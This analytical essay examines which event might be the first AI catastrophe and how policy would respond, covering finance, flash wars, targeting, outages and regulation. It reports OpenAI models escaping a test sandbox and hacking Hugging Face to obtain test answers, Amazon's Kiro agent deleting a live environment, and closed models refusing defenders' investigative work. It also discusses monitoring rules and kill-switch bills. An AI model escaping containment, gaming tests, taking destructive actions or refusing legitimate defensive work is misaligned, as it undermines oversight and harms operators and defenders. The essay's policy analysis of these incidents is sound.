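Dependence on a few suppliers is already a practical problem. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), from November, cites recent Google Cloud and Microsoft outages as examples of one provider's failure affecting many firms at once. Liz Oakes, another committee member, explains how such an outage can lead to a shortage of cash. Payments stop, so firms cannot deliver the collateral they owe or meet demands for more. Customers lose confidence and withdraw money, leaving the firms more vulnerable to further problems. An outage would count as an AI catastrophe if it began with an AI system's error and did enough damage, but an ordinary cloud outage would not, even if the customers were AI companies.

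Cyberattacks on banks worry officials most now. In August, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, warning the G20's finance ministers about the most advanced models (FSB, 2026). Bailey fears that these models could change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and undermine confidence across the system, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) treats new kinds of attack as a smaller concern than AI exploiting a single flaw across many firms that use the same technology.

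In July the Bank of England considered three ways this could develop. In the best case, defenders keep up with attackers but must constantly install fixes. In an intermediate case, the big banks are well protected, but attackers or failed repairs disable a smaller supplier that many of them use. In the worst case, known flaws accumulate faster than firms can fix them, and disruption spreads through payments, trading and settlement. An attack that led to the worst case would count as a catastrophe caused by misuse, provided investigators could show that AI had made it possible or much larger.

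A fall in the value of AI companies looks like the closest financial disaster. In the IMF blog post *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) examine 14 circular deals made since 2023. In a circular deal, a supplier might invest in an AI company that promises to spend the money on the supplier's products. Across the 14 deals, companies received about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt finance in return for promising future revenue worth $1.4 trillion. If an AI company in such a deal gets into difficulty, the supplier loses expected sales as well as the value of its stake, and the debt behind the deal becomes riskier.

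AI shares fell sharply after the US midterm elections in November, and the Bank of England found that hedge funds made the fall worse by selling to reduce their borrowing. The damage to other markets was limited. Lenders would bear more of the losses in a bigger fall, because the largest cloud companies are on course to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, around 8% of the world's investment-grade total.

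Such a crash could easily cost more than $100 billion, but it does not belong among AI accidents, just as historians do not list the collapse of British railway shares in the 1840s among train accidents. The test of whether the damage would have happened without AI would include the crash if read literally, since there would be no AI boom without AI. But the cause would be investors' mistaken hopes for profits, and every AI system could be working perfectly at the time.

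### Flash wars

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, applied the lesson of the flash crash to weapons. He described a "flash war", in which automated systems start or escalate fighting faster than people can intervene. A side that waits for a person to approve every shot may lose to one that doesn't, so armed forces have a reason to automate. Rivals also keep their software secret, so neither can test how their systems will interact. Suppose a patrol drone mistakes a harmless signal for an attack and fires. The other side's defences return fire automatically, and the first side's systems now detect a real attack. Many units could be fighting before either government learns that the first shot was a mistake. An exchange can suspend trading for everyone, but nobody can halt both armies, and a side that pauses alone puts itself at risk.

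The weakest part of the flash war argument is the step from a skirmish to a war. Ships and aircraft take time to move, ammunition runs out, and governments can choose to treat a clash as an accident. The danger is greater in missile defence and cyberspace, where an exchange can be over in seconds. But a flash war could kill 50 people without becoming a full war, because the loss of one airliner or warship would be enough. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, which relied heavily on automation, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members.

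In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, they chose an action on a scale from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, but full strategic nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave way completely. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when a stated deadline was near.

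Those results are a good reason not to let such models command nuclear forces, and no government is known to do so. They are weaker evidence about flash wars. The players took turns, so the experiment could not test whether speed itself causes escalation. No humans played the same games for comparison, and a model may take more risks when it recognises that it is playing a game. The three models are also no longer the most advanced.

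Supporters of military AI argue that people under pressure make deadly mistakes that machines could prevent. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. At United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2018, the US government argued that similar technology could help commanders identify civilians and strike more accurately. The *Vincennes* case supports this argument, although the crew had accurate data and still misread it when they had only minutes to decide.

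### Air strikes planned with AI

AI-assisted targeting may already have contributed to an attack that killed more than 50 people. In April 2025, *The New York Times* reported that Israeli intelligence had used an AI audio tool to help locate Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, in Gaza. The Israeli air strike that killed Biari on 31 October 2023 also killed more than 125 civilians, according to the monitoring group Airwars.

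The death toll is well above LEAP's threshold, but the role of AI is less clear. The tool narrowed the search, while people decided to strike a crowded area and chose the bombs. Israel might have found Biari without it. The strike therefore meets the definition of an AI-enabled catastrophe only if it would not have happened without the tool, which the newspaper's account does not establish.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, citing six intelligence officers, reported that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers reportedly sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving it, although they knew the program was wrong in roughly one case in ten. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts. If the officers' account is right, many separate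 strikes could together have killed far more than 50 people without any single strike counting as the first catastrophe.

The strike on a girls' school in Minab on 28 February attracted the most attention of any case in the 2026 Iran war. Iranian officials said it killed more than 160 people. In March *The New York Times* reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible and traced the error to outdated targeting data. *The Washington Post* reported the same month that US forces were using AI to help sort and prioritise targets in the campaign. Neither report established that AI had selected the school.

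Old data can mislead a human analyst as easily as a machine. AI could still have contributed indirectly by producing targets faster than people could check them. US forces said they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Outpacing human checks is a plausible way for AI to cause a disaster, but the published findings on Minab do not show that this happened there.

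### From a software fault to a wide outage

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024, which nobody has attributed to AI, shows how far one ordinary mistake can spread. CrowdStrike sent customers an update that made its software look for a 21st piece of data when there were only 20. Windows computers crashed when the software tried to read the missing item. A fault in the company's automatic checks had let the update through, and it went to all customers at once. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

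Parametrix, an insurance analytics firm, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 cost the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, about $5.4 billion. An outage would have to cost these companies about 19 times as much to reach $100 billion. That is more likely than it may seem, because Microsoft estimated that the faulty update affected under 1% of Windows computers. A threshold based on deaths could be easier to reach. A later study of 2,232 US hospitals detected disruption at 759 of them, although it did not measure harm to patients.

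AI could cause a similar failure by writing the faulty code. A programmer asks a model for a change, the code passes tests that the same model wrote, and a reviewer with dozens of other changes to read approves it. The tests may miss the fault because they are based on the same misunderstanding as the code. If the software runs on millions of machines, the failure could then unfold much as it did in 2024.

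An AI agent with permission to change live systems could also do the damage directly. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption to one of the company's cloud services by deciding to delete and rebuild its working environment. The effects were small because the interruption was limited to a minor service in one region. Amazon blamed a person who had given the agent too much access. Both accounts can be true, and a larger accident would probably lead to the same disagreement. The Bank of England concluded from other recent incidents that firms need to monitor agents closely and restrict what they can access.

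Fixing software to prevent cyberattacks adds a further risk, because every fix is a change that could go wrong, and companies that fear an attack have less time to test it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month of 2026 with the help of AI, around 20 times its usual number. The Financial Stability Board warned in June that rushed or badly executed repairs could add to the problem, according to MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026). The best protection is to send an update to a few machines first and stop automatically if they fail, but a hospital that delays an urgent fix to do this stays exposed to hackers for longer.

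### What incident databases can and cannot predict

Researchers have tried to forecast AI disasters from records of smaller incidents. The AI Incident Database collects cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches reputable news media for reports of AI-related harm. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents from the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. Much of the recent growth has come from deliberate misuse, especially scams, impersonation and disinformation, but system failures have also increased.

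At 55% a year, the total would be about nine times as high after five years. A statistical forecast built on the same database similarly projects 6 to 11 times as many recorded incidents a year by 2030. It fits a curve that allows for faster growth after about 2021. It assumes that incidents occur independently, that growth will continue and that no new policy will slow it. In tests on 2022 to 2024, the method did not always beat a simple average of recent years, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged.

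These forecasts predict what people will report, which depends on journalists' interest and volunteers' time as well as the amount of harm. The databases also differ in what they include. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that some definitions include near misses while others require actual harm. They also ask whether the same failure across many deployments of a model is one incident or many. A fault that shut down a thousand hospitals could therefore appear as one entry or a thousand.

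Whether an AI-enabled catastrophe has already happened depends partly on what counts as AI. The AI Incident Database includes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which an automated flight-control system repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The system followed fixed rules, so most people would not call it AI. If it does count, the 50-death threshold was passed in October 2018, when the first crash killed 189 people.

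The main problem is that frequent small harms provide little information about rare large ones, and a larger database would not solve it. If a database held 1,500 incidents and none was a catastrophe, the true share of catastrophes could still be as high as about 3 in 1,500, or 0.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level, even if the incidents were a random sample. With 2,000 new incidents a year, that would allow anything from zero to four catastrophes annually. Another thousand reports of deepfake scams would narrow this range but add no information about power grids or air defences.

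Assuming that incidents are independent is also least reliable for the accidents that matter most here, in which one fault causes many failures at once. Near misses would be more useful, such as a faulty update that engineers stopped after ten machines or an agent that tried to shut down the wrong server. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely used system for this.

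## How governments and the public would respond

The first AI catastrophe will lead to new rules only if people notice it, blame AI for it, want AI restrained as a result and have a workable rule ready to pass. If each step had a 70% chance and the steps were independent, all four would happen 24% of the time (0.7^4). In practice they are linked, because a public already worried about AI is more likely both to blame it and to demand restraint.

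### From event to policy

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible disaster that puts a problem on the political agenda. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that policy changes when people recognise a problem while specialists have a solution ready and the political mood favours action. A disaster can make people see the problem and shift the mood, but it seldom produces a solution, and the opportunity soon passes.

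Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). Earthquakes led to more serious discussion of prevention in the US Congress than hurricanes did. Birkland argued this was because seismologists and engineers were organised and knew which measures they wanted, while no comparable group was pushing for measures against hurricanes.

Eight conditions matter for a disaster to lead to restraint on AI. The disaster has to happen, and early enough that governments can still act. It has to be vivid, sudden and surprising, since people get used to harm that grows slowly. People then have to attribute it to AI, rightly or wrongly, and turn against further AI development instead of asking for more of it. Someone also has to be promoting a workable policy.

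### Epidemics, blackouts and wars

An engineered epidemic would be vivid and sudden, but tracing it to AI would be very hard. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and a virus made with a chatbot's help might look no different from one made without it. An AI company that had kept its records could search them for the conversation, though it might not be willing to publish what it found, and the maker of an open-weight model would have no records to search.

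Even if a biological attack were clearly linked to AI, people might not turn against AI, because doctors would be using it to look for vaccines. *Will there be warning shots?* imagines companies insisting after such an attack that they must hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence. The piece appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues for halting the most advanced AI research.

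An attack on infrastructure would be easier to link to AI, since software that works faster than any human leaves evidence of its speed. Whether people cared would depend on how much the attack disrupted their lives. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In May 2021, criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued for petrol. Within three weeks, the US government ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks.

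That response strengthened defence, and an AI-enabled attack would probably do the same. After its own models broke into another company in July 2026, OpenAI argued that such models could also help defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. That argument would become less persuasive if defences kept failing. Attacks are now so common that another may not surprise anyone.

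Military use is the least likely of the three to bring restraint. Much of it is secret, and armies have adopted AI gradually, so there may be no single moment of shock. When an AI weapon succeeds, other governments want one. Ukraine's armed forces say their ground robots let them lose machines instead of soldiers, which is a strong reason for any public to want more of them. A strike that killed civilians could have a different effect, but only if people blamed AI, and the preliminary inquiry into the Minab school strike traced the error to old data.

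### What earlier disasters led to

In autumn 1937 a US company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide that contained a poisonous solvent. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The law did not require the company to test the product for safety, and officials could seize it only because the word "elixir" on the label falsely implied that it contained alcohol. A bill to replace the drug law of 1906 had been stuck in Congress since 1933. Legislators added a requirement, still in force, that manufacturers show a new drug is safe before selling it, and President Roosevelt signed the bill in June 1938.

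Nearly everything favoured regulation in that case. Nobody seriously disputed the cause, the danger came from a product that companies sold openly, and a bill was waiting. The cause of an AI catastrophe could easily be disputed.

Governments can also respond to a disaster with a bad plan that some officials already favored. The United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by invading Iraq in March 2003, although Iraq had not carried them out. The website If Anyone Builds It points out that some US officials had already wanted to topple Iraq's government. It suggests that politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The site favors such a ban, but opponents could reasonably call it an overreaction.

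Germany's response to the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 is a closer parallel, because it concerned a technology. The government closed eight of its 17 reactors that year and the last three in April 2023. It also had a plan ready, because Germany had passed a nuclear phase-out in 2002 and postponed it only months before the accident. Coal replaced much of the lost electricity. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. Supporters of the phase-out reply that it removed the risk of a nuclear accident in Germany and avoided producing more nuclear waste.

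COVID-19 killed at least 15 million people but led to little preparation for the next pandemic. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about laboratory leaks and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Strict limits did not follow, even though there was at least a small chance that such work had caused the pandemic. As of August 2025, If Anyone Builds It reported that this research was continuing largely unfettered around the world, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. The issue had also become partisan, which made agreement harder. Countries adopted a World Health Organization pandemic agreement in May 2025, without the United States, but left its central provisions on sharing virus samples and vaccines for later talks.

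The size of a disaster predicts the response poorly. American drug law changed permanently after about a hundred deaths, but risky virus research has continued mostly as before even though COVID-19 killed millions.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models had done it.

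Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small, so this was a warning shot at most. OpenAI used that term in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August. By then it had paused part of the training of its latest models and moved staff to safety work, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. New rules require automatic monitoring of the models' reasoning in many tests and training runs. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a separate investigation on the same day.

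OpenAI's review also shows how easily an organisation can miss a warning. One of its teams noticed some of the misbehaviour in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. The company's monitoring system did not cover these tests. OpenAI calculates that the August version of the system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face.

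The public learned of all this only because both companies chose to disclose it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which require AI companies to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as injury or more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in arguably met some of those conditions, but it is doubtful that it met them all. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need a report before they can tell whether such conditions are met.

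On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the draft was dated 13 July, three days before anyone outside the companies knew of the break-in. This is the pattern Kingdon described, in which an event draws attention to a solution that somebody has already written.

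The sponsors wrote the bill before the break-in, so it does not fit the event well. It covers incidents only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began inside a test. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it also applies only to systems that companies offer to others, and OpenAI had not released the more powerful model involved. To be covered, a system must have cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day.

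In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If it doesn't, his election as chair of the House Democratic caucus should help him next year.

A broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set federal rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Its sponsors published a draft in June and introduced the bill, also on 23 July. The break-in led one of them, Suhas Subramanyam, to seek additional rules for containing models during testing, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations in the areas it covers. In November another sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, but she had not published the new text by the end of the month.

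State officials pressed OpenAI more directly. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company in August to demand more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. More than four months after the disclosure, the incident had led OpenAI to change its practices considerably but had not led to a federal law.

### The export-control order of June 2026

The US government had acted faster a month before the break-in, without any catastrophe. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that IAPP's *A View from DC* describes as a pivot towards oversight of the most powerful models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) explains that the order set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On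 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, links the change of policy to AI's growing ability to help hackers. The models' capabilities were enough to alarm officials, and export controls let them act without a vote in Congress. The order to Anthropic came two days after LEAP's survey closed. LEAP's panel had given even odds of a safety restriction by 2030, and the order may already count as one, depending on whether a national security measure qualifies.

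The policy came quickly but did not necessarily address the right problem. Toner points out that tests before release do not cover how companies use unreleased models internally, which is how the Hugging Face incident began. She proposes running the same tests every few months on each company's best model, whether or not it has been released.

### Whether a disaster would help

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a private conversation with the head of a leading AI company in early 2026. In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell recalls the executive saying that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would be the best case, because it would make governments regulate and the other scenarios were so grim. Russell did not name the executive, so nobody can check the account or ask what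 kind of regulation the executive had in mind.

Chernobyl is a mixed precedent. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September countries had adopted treaties on warning one another about nuclear accidents and helping afterwards. They did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994.

Campaigners for a pause in AI development often reject waiting for a disaster, both because people would die and because they think an event is a warning only to people who already understand what it means. Suppose an AI system that controls hospital equipment causes thousands of deaths. The first reports might blame a power cut at one hospital and a faulty update at another, and most people would have lost interest by the time investigators found the common cause. On this view, campaigners have to do just as much to persuade people whether or not a disaster is coming. The history of drug and earthquake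 policy supports them, since in both cases organised groups had been working for change before the disasters.

Others think governments don't need a disaster to act. Concern about AI has risen quickly in 2026 without one, job losses could add to it, and the worst AI risks threaten politicians personally in a way that most industrial accidents do not. The June order is good evidence that governments can act early. Some of these optimists compare AI to nuclear weapons, but that precedent is less encouraging. Governments grasped the power of the atomic bomb before anyone had exploded one, but they responded by building it, and the 1946 American proposal for international control failed.

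Competition could also prevent a response even if everyone understands the warning. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hurts both sides equally. In a simplified example, the winner gains 100, the loser gains nothing, and launching an unsafe system carries a 20% chance of a disaster in which each side loses 1,000. If a rival is about to launch anyway, a company that launches first can expect 100 − 200 = −100, while one that holds back can expect 0 − 200 = −200, so launching is better by 100. If each side would lose 10,000 instead, the figures become −1,900 and −2,000, and launching is still better by 100. The expected loss from the disaster is the same whether or not the company launches, so learning that the disaster would be worse than expected gives neither side a reason to stop.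 Tan concludes that disasters short of human extinction will not slow the race.

The choice depends on whether the rival will launch anyway. If the rival would also hold back, holding back is worth 0 and launching is worth −100, so both sides do better by waiting. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can last once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. A warning shot could therefore lead to restraint if it convinced both sides of the danger and each could trust the other to stop. Tan proposes either making whoever causes a disaster pay for it, since that cost does not cancel out, or sharing the winner's gains.

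OpenAI's pause is weak evidence against the bleakest version of this model, because the company accepted delays without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But it still released its Astra models within months, so the pause does not show that a company would give up the lead.

### Fears of a hasty response

Many people in technology and politics worry more about the reaction to an AI disaster than about the disaster itself. Some, such as the investor Marc Andreessen in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, argue that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. The German reactor closures show that deaths caused by caution can be real and easy to overlook, because nobody can identify the particular people who died. The argument is weaker against narrow rules, such as a duty to report incidents, because they would delay AI very little.

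A second fear is that large companies will use a crisis to shut out competitors. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and that established firms might ask for safety rules to protect themselves. That October, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported a California law exempting smaller developers. Sixteen months after Vance's speech, the same administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which suggests that a government's general dislike of regulation does not reliably predict what it will do when it feels threatened.

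Advocates of open models fear that these models would be the easiest target for regulation. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a largely automated spying campaign, Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that he was being played by people who wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence. A mandatory off switch would be a problem for open models because a company that gives its model away cannot switch off other people's copies. The revenue threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act would exempt most makers of free models, but Congress might not include such an exemption if it legislated in haste after a catastrophe.

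The Hugging Face incident gave these advocates a good example. When the company's security staff asked leading closed models to analyse records of the attack, the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used a Chinese open-weight model on their own computers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, concluded that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". A ban on open-weight models would have made that investigation harder. The counterargument is that open-weight models also help attackers. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face special access intended for vetted defenders. Such access would meet part of Delangue's concern, but the companies providing it would still decide who counts as a defender.

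Critics also distrust the officials who would hold emergency powers. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, argued that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". The bill does require consultation with the Commerce Department and intelligence officials first. But it defines loss of control broadly, to include a risky action that the developer did not intend, according to Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*. A clearer definition and quick court review would answer much of this criticism while keeping the power to stop a dangerous system.

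### Forecasts of the response

Forecasters have rarely tried to predict the policy response, and their few attempts are pessimistic. Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) asks whether the policy response would be insufficient. In early 2025, Metaculus users put the chance at 69%. Only 22 people had made a forecast, and "insufficient" is a matter of judgement. An extreme overreaction would presumably count as sufficient, so the remaining 31% covers bad policy as well as good.

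The AI researcher Leo Gao asked Manifold's users how companies would react. His question, *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, would resolve yes only if a single event made at least two major AI organisations, from a list that included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, sharply change direction and put much more effort into keeping AI under control. Users gave this a 16% chance in April 2025 and 18% that December. In summer 2026 OpenAI came close to the reaction described when it publicly called the Hugging Face incident a warning shot and moved staff to safety work, but one company's reaction was not enough for a yes.
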